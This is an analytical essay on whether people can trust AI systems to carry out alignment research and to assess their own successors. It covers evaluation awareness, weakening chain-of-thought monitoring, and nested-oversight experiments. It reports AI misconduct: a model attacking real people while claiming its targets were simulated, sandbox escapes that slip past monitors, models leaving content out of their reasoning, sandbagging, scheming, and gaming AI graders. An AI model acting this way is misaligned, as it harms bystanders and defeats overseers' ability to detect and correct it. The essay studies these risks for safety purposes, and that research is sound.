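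Some situations are too dangerous to set up. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Its plan starts by making sure an AI follows instructions on safe inputs. However thorough that work is, people still have to infer how the AI would behave on dangerous ones.

### Tests that the model recognises

In a behavioural test, evaluators put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. For example, they might give an automated researcher a chance to falsify a result and see whether it does. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, passing many such tests is good evidence that it will behave well in use.

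That condition is becoming harder to establish. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that considers this possibility isn't necessarily sure of it, and may still behave as it always would. But a model that behaved well only under observation could produce the same results.

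Evaluators could lose much of their evidence if they exclude tests in which the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If every test counts, evaluators can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such situations. If they exclude 960 because the model wrote that it might be in a test, the other 40 let them rule out only rates above about 7%. Even that limit may be too low, because the model could have suspected a test without writing it down, and the remaining 40 situations may be unlike the ones that matter most.

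If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence, but the suspicion doesn't excuse bad behaviour in the same way. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers did similar things, though less prominently.

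Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage.

Evaluators could make tests more realistic or replay situations from actual use. Both should help, but more capable models may get better at detecting the remaining differences between tests and real use. Evaluators could also examine the model's reasoning at the time it acted.

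### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer or act. People or other AI systems can read it for signs of deception or a forbidden plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes this as a unique opportunity for safety.

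The method works best if developers base rewards only on the results of the model's reasoning. The model then has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. If developers punished every suspicious sentence, the model might learn to follow the plan without writing it down. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to protect it from such pressure.

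OpenAI reported earlier that its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor, while warning that this might not last. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, so they can't keep training pressure entirely away from the reasoning.
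- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do much more without writing any reasoning at all.

AISI's tests support the last two points. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had reached about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

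If the reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on what a model does. AISI also tested a monitor that could see models' actions but not their reasoning. It asked the models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off.

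Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from these tests that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. A monitor that catches half of all bad plans is still worth having, but when a monitor finds nothing, that is weaker evidence of good conduct than it was a year ago.

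Even if a model's reasoning were perfectly legible, it would be better evidence about whether the model is honest than about whether its conclusions are right. The agent in the deception study left out the crashed runs in good faith, so a monitor looking for bad intentions would have been correct to find none.

Researchers may be able to replace some of the lost information by examining a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey says this has become more urgent as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses partly on detecting misaligned thinking that is unwritten. Pachocki also sees promise in monitoring both written reasoning and internal activity. The proposed deception probe would examine internal activity, so a company that relied on it would still face the disputed question of whether small models resemble large ones.

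### Carlsmith's plan: start with what people can check

Carlsmith proposes building trust gradually. The goal is an AI system that does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, with people still free to supervise it. Developers would start with research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and use a great deal of it to improve and test how they evaluate the rest. Conceptual research, which rests on argument alone, would come last.

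For example, automated researchers could study whether AI assistance really helps people judge work beyond their expertise:

- Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help.
- They could train a model only on data from before a certain date and have it forecast what happened next.
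- They could build a simulated society, have models predict the effects of a policy, and then run the simulation to see who was right.

Automated researchers could also run very large numbers of behavioural tests, look for patterns that predict how a model will act in new situations, and develop better tools for examining its internal activity.

Carlsmith gives several reasons for optimism. Scientists have a good record of evaluating experimental work in biology and physics, and alignment researchers, unlike biologists, can inspect every part of the system they study and repeat experiments at the speed of a computer. Companies also want AI to do reliable research in other fields, so they will spend money on many of the same evaluation problems.

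The plan depends on people being able to build such a system without first making major conceptual advances. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about this, but accepts that the argument for trusting the system would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. The tests also have to use questions whose answers somebody knows, or on which experts largely agree. Philosophers often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is forceful, even when they disagree about the conclusion, so the tests can cover some conceptual work. A method that passes them might still fail on the disputed questions people most need it for.

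The tests could be most useful when they fail. If physicists can't tell good string theory from bad with a model's help, a developer learns at little risk that it shouldn't rely on the same method for a safety assessment.

Scheming would undermine much of the plan. A scheming model could do excellent work wherever people can check it and sabotage the rest. It could also hold back its best ideas (*sandbagging*). People couldn't use its record on checkable tasks to judge its other work, so they would have to judge that work directly. Carlsmith thinks they might still get useful empirical research from such a model, with strong checks and strict limits on what it can do, but calls this very dangerous and would use any such research mainly to rule out scheming in later systems.

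In 2025, Carlsmith thought the models of the time were probably not scheming, and that the first capable automated researchers might not be either if developers built them in similar ways. The more a developer relies on this assumption, the more it needs the behavioural tests and monitoring that have since become less reliable. The plan also takes time that a company in a race may not have, and it has to remain safe when one model hands work to the next.

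### Whether trust needs proof

Some people who want to automate alignment research think verification is the wrong thing to demand. They argue that delegation requires suitable conditions for trust, but not prior proof that the model is aligned. Human institutions work this way. Scientists use a field's results without repeating every experiment, and they work with new colleagues without proof that they are honest.

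This view also has a practical reason behind it. Part of alignment research is testing whether a model breaks certain principles, and part is deciding what those principles require in cases their authors didn't foresee. The second task has no answer key. If people insisted on verifying every such decision, they would have to make them all themselves and could delegate only the testing.

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists can trust results they haven't checked because they can question the methods of the researchers who produced them and hold those researchers responsible. In Koskinen's view, an AI system can't be responsible in this way, so people can rely on it but not trust it, and should rely on it only when little is at stake.

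Supporters of delegation reply that people can get what they need from accountability without moral responsibility. They compare an AI system with an official who has to apply general rules to unusual cases. Such a system would need to handle cases the rules don't settle, do so in a stable and predictable way, and be *corrigible*, meaning that people can find and correct its mistakes.

One objection is that trust without verification is risky, because each of these conditions is a factual claim about the model that someone has to establish. People can test whether a model handles unusual cases predictably, but only in cases they have thought of. They can correct its mistakes only if they notice them, and they often can't, which is why they are delegating the work. Supporters accept that a model that behaves differently during tests fails the corrigibility condition, because its mistakes may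 not show up in the tests.

The supporters are right that proof of alignment is too strict a standard, since people don't apply it to each other. But people would still need to verify something without it. They would check facts about the model instead of its research, and they would rely on the same track records, behavioural tests and monitoring for evidence.

How good that evidence has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose accepting an AI system's conclusion brings a benefit *B* if it is right and a loss *L* if it is wrong, while rejecting it brings neither. If *p* is the probability that the conclusion is right, accepting it is worthwhile on average when

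*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

If the loss and the benefit are equal, *p* only has to exceed 50%. If the loss is nine times the benefit, *p* has to exceed 90%, and if it is 9,999 times the benefit, 99.99%. A company can sensibly let a model with a good record choose which of 50 routine experiments to run first without checking the choice. The same record might be far too weak to justify accepting the model's unchecked conclusion that its successor is safe to release.

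## How the problem changes from one model generation to the next

After a model passes its safety assessment, a successor soon follows and needs its own assessment. By then people have usually handed more of the research to AI, including some of the research behind the assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how fast this is happening, and some of their staff have described how it has changed their work.

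### What people still do at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to OpenAI, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked until June 2026. By mid-August, the ratio had reached 3.1 agent-days per human day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures running time, including that of agents started by other agents. An agent that spends all night failing to fix a bug therefore adds as much to the total as one that spends the night making a discovery. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless described the figure as more than three days of research output.

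OpenAI's finding that people stepped in during over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks is more informative. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy a system.

Bodkin and colleagues cite figures showing that, as of August 2026, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development work and "led" 26% of it. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work.

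By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and human review had become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes first. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which skilled engineers had missed.

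Anthropic thinks people are still better at research judgement, including deciding which results to trust. It tested this on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a working session in an unhelpful direction. A Claude model that knew how the session had ended compared the researcher's choice with what other Claude models suggested doing next. Opus 4.5's suggestion was better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, which is about five months newer, did better 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

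Two people at OpenAI describe a bigger change in their own habits. Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more, writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models drive. Selsam's work as an early developer of Lean suggests an interest in verification. A colleague who posts under the name roon wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to ask one copy of the model Astra to read another's output. By roon's estimate, people were still reading the code one to one and a half generations earlier.

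These accounts are good evidence that some researchers at a leading company recently stopped reading the code they rely on, but they don't show how common this is. Selsam was writing to warn about AI risk, roon's remark was a social media post, and both may use agents more than their colleagues do. In mid-August, a tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day, over ten times as much as the median researcher. The accounts also don't show that more errors get through, because someone who skips the code may still study the tests and the results. The fall in review comments on open-source AI projects doesn't show whether more errors get through either.

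The companies' own figures have a different weakness. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, partly by whether the agent needed no corrections. If neither the user nor the judging model notices a mistake, the session counts as a success. Most of the rise probably comes from better work, but less attentive users would also push the figure up.

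Staff surveys are weaker evidence still. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends that the company reword its surveys, ask more people and offer finer-grained answers. People also disagree about how much such a gain would speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the gain it observed, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough.

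METR later investigated from inside Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speedup. METR also concluded that AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. People at Anthropic therefore still take part in the work, even where they no longer read all of it.

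### What each assessment has to deliver

Both companies want to go further. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, says the intended end point is for people's only role to be reading the results of AI-run experiments and reviewing AI-written reports.

Many plans for safely reaching superhuman AI rely on a chain of agents, each more capable than the one before. In the version Bowkis and colleagues describe, people first establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming. Copies of Agent 0 then work with people to find ways to align Agent 1 and assess its overall safety. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the team that assesses Agent 2, and so on. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that such schemes are attractive because, if weak systems can reliably oversee stronger ones, people don't have to supervise superhuman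 systems with human judgement alone.

Each assessment has to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 95% of the models rated 95% likely not to be scheming really aren't. A calibrated assessment that finds a high risk is still a success, because the developer knows to stop, whereas an overconfident one breaks the chain without anyone noticing.

If the new model will help with the next assessment, Bowkis and colleagues say, the current assessment must estimate both whether that model is safe and whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to produce another calibrated assessment. A model with no hidden goals could fail the second requirement because its mistakes are too hard to spot. This requirement becomes harder to meet over time, because more capable agents design more elaborate experiments and could misbehave in more ways, so each assessment has more to rule out.

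The assessment also must come before the new model starts doing research, which may be well before its public release. Bodkin and colleagues note that companies use their newest models internally first, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not yet public. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from roughly $150 in early July to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that the jump began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and moved it to more secure research environments. If Willison is right, the model was speeding up research before the company had that evidence. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal to make companies wait before using a new model for AI research,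 which would leave time to assess it.

### Five links at 95%

If each link in a five-link chain independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten links, it is about 60%. For a five-link chain to have a 95% chance of holding, each link would need about a 99% chance of being sound.

If each link really is 95% likely to be sound, shared errors usually make the whole chain more likely to hold, because the failures fall together in fewer chains.

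| How the five links are related | Chance that all five are sound |
|---|---|
| No two can fail together | 75% |
| They are independent | 77% |
| There is a 3% chance of one mistake that spoils all five, and the other failures are independent | 87% |
| They all fail together or not at all | 95% |

People who don't know about a shared mistake will probably overestimate how sound every link is. Suppose the five assessments, like the ten papers in the earlier example, share a theory that has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the chain fails if the theory is wrong. The chance that all five links are sound is then 0.8 × 0.77, or about 62%.

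Shared mistakes are also harder to correct. Suppose the first assessment contains an honest mistake, and each of the four later ones has an independent 50% chance of exposing it. At least one of them will expose it about 94% of the time. If all the later assessors make the same assumption that caused the mistake, none of them will expose it.

### Experiments with weaker overseers and stronger systems

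The 95% figure is only an illustration. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues tried to estimate from experiments how often such links hold. They note that other dangerous technologies have numerical limits on risk. For instance, US rules require the annual chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000.

They had language models play four games, each between a *Guard*, which represents the overseer, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat oversight:

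- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) discuss which player is secretly eliminating them and vote on whom to remove.
- In Debate, the judge is the Guard and both debaters are Houdinis.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model narrates events and decides whether the escape worked.

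The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, as chess organisations do. A Guard with rating *G* beats a Houdini with rating *H* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

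In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, which is what an overseer would want. In Mafia, greater ability helped both sides, but it helped Guards somewhat more. Backdoor Code was the most worrying because greater ability helped Houdinis a lot and Guards very little. The stronger Houdinis were more likely to produce flaws that worked, but they didn't hide them any better.

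In *nested* oversight, a trusted Guard oversees a somewhat stronger system, which becomes the trusted Guard for a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply together each step's chance of success to estimate how often the whole process would work. They did this for a final system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

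| Game | Chance that nested oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success is even less likely with stronger systems. Wargames has the lowest success rate even though greater ability mostly helps the Guard in that game, presumably because the Houdini starts with a large advantage.

Splitting a gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but every added step is another chance to fail. In one of the paper's examples, the final system is 500 points above the first Guard, and each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. A Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. The table applies the formula to that case and to a game with an 800-point advantage.

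| Number of steps | Each step succeeds (200-point advantage) | All succeed | Each step succeeds (800-point advantage) | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% | 96% | 92% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% | 97% | 93% |
| 5 | 64% | 11% | 98% | 92% |
| 10 | 70% | 3% | 99% | 88% |

With the smaller advantage, a system no more capable than its Guard still gets past it 24% of the time, so adding steps soon does more harm than good. Small steps are enough only if the oversight method strongly favours the Guard when the two are evenly matched. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for methods with this property, and for ones in which greater ability helps the Guard more than it helps the system being overseen.

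Every Houdini had instructions to win, so the percentages describe oversight of systems that are trying to evade it, not the chance that a real safety assessment is right. If only one system in ten tried, a method that stopped 51.7% of those attempts would let about 5% of all systems through. But the games don't include the honest mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

Other assumptions could make the estimates too high or too low. The calculation treats the steps as independent and any system that has passed one as fully trusted. The Guards were AI models working without people, although many of the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a human reader. Describing an escape to a narrator is very different from carrying one out. Chatbot Arena partly measures what people like rather than general ability.

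Work published in 2026 has used the framework without testing a whole chain. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between unequal language models, adopts the idea that the size of the capability gap affects how oversight fails, and cites experiments in which stronger models deceived their weaker supervisors more as the gap grew. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers a method, with mathematical guarantees, for a weak overseer to supervise an agent's sequence of actions while the agent is in use. The method relies on conformal techniques, which use past cases to set a threshold. Guarantees of this kind usually require new cases to resemble the old ones, and those from a new model generation may not.

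### Can the steps stay small?

Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the older model may be able to do the research needed to align the newer one. The evidence that deception grows with the capability gap supports keeping the steps small. Anthropic tested one such step on a small scale when Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, though people had already chosen the audit that measured the experiment's success.

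Keeping the steps between models small takes deliberate effort. Anthropic says the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a developer releasing three models a year would double the task length with each release, while one releasing a model every month would raise it by about 19% each time. Monthly models would be much closer to their predecessors, but people would have a quarter of the time to assess each one, and the chain would have four times as many links.

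The steps between model generations may also get bigger as AI takes over AI research. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, thinks full automation of this research could take from several months to several years. After that, better training methods would directly produce more and better automated researchers, which could improve the methods again. A developer that assessed its models on a fixed schedule would then face a bigger step each time.

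Developers could respond by slowing down. Kahn reports that Pachocki wrote in September that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a company can hold back one generation without stopping all its research. After it restricted Astra, computing power for experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to experiments with other models. But other research can also bring the next generation closer, so restricting one model doesn't necessarily give people more time to understand it.

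### How errors could build up unseen

Even small steps are safe only if people and models notice the mistakes made at each step. *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

Models could become less likely to report their own mistakes over several generations without any single assessment looking bad. Suppose each new model reports 10% fewer of its mistakes than the last, and assessors treat any change below 15% as normal variation. They would accept each new model, but after five such drops the latest would report 41% fewer than the first. Comparing it with the first model would reveal the drift, provided people had kept the original test and the latest model didn't recognise it.

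Selsam fears that models may already be close to systematically biasing their advice on alignment, perhaps because of their preferences about how developers will train future models, but gives no measurements. Such a bias would affect the research that goes into the next assessment, and small steps would do little to expose it.

Newer models aren't always easier to trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but poor at working out what users want, and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression. But when each model generation helps check the next, AI models do much of the grading, so a successor with this skill could score well without being more trustworthy.

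Both views predict good scores on the latest model, so those scores can't show which view is right. Researchers would learn more by re-examining the assessments of several past models with better tools. If small steps had kept each gap checkable, they should find few serious mistakes, and no more in recent assessments than in early ones. If errors were building up, they should find the same mistakes repeated from one assessment to the next, with new ones added each time. Anthropic warns that people may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell which trend they are on.

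Developers could also test the chain on a series of older models. One team would plant a flaw in the first model, such as a habit of leaving failed experiments out of its reports. Each model would then help train and assess the next, without the people or models involved knowing about the flaw. If small steps work, later assessments should catch the flaw, and more often when the same range of ability is divided into more steps. If the flaw reaches the last model and every assessment along the way reports a low risk, errors can build up unnoticed. Catching the flaw would be less conclusive, because a flaw that people thought to plant is probably one they could also think to look for.
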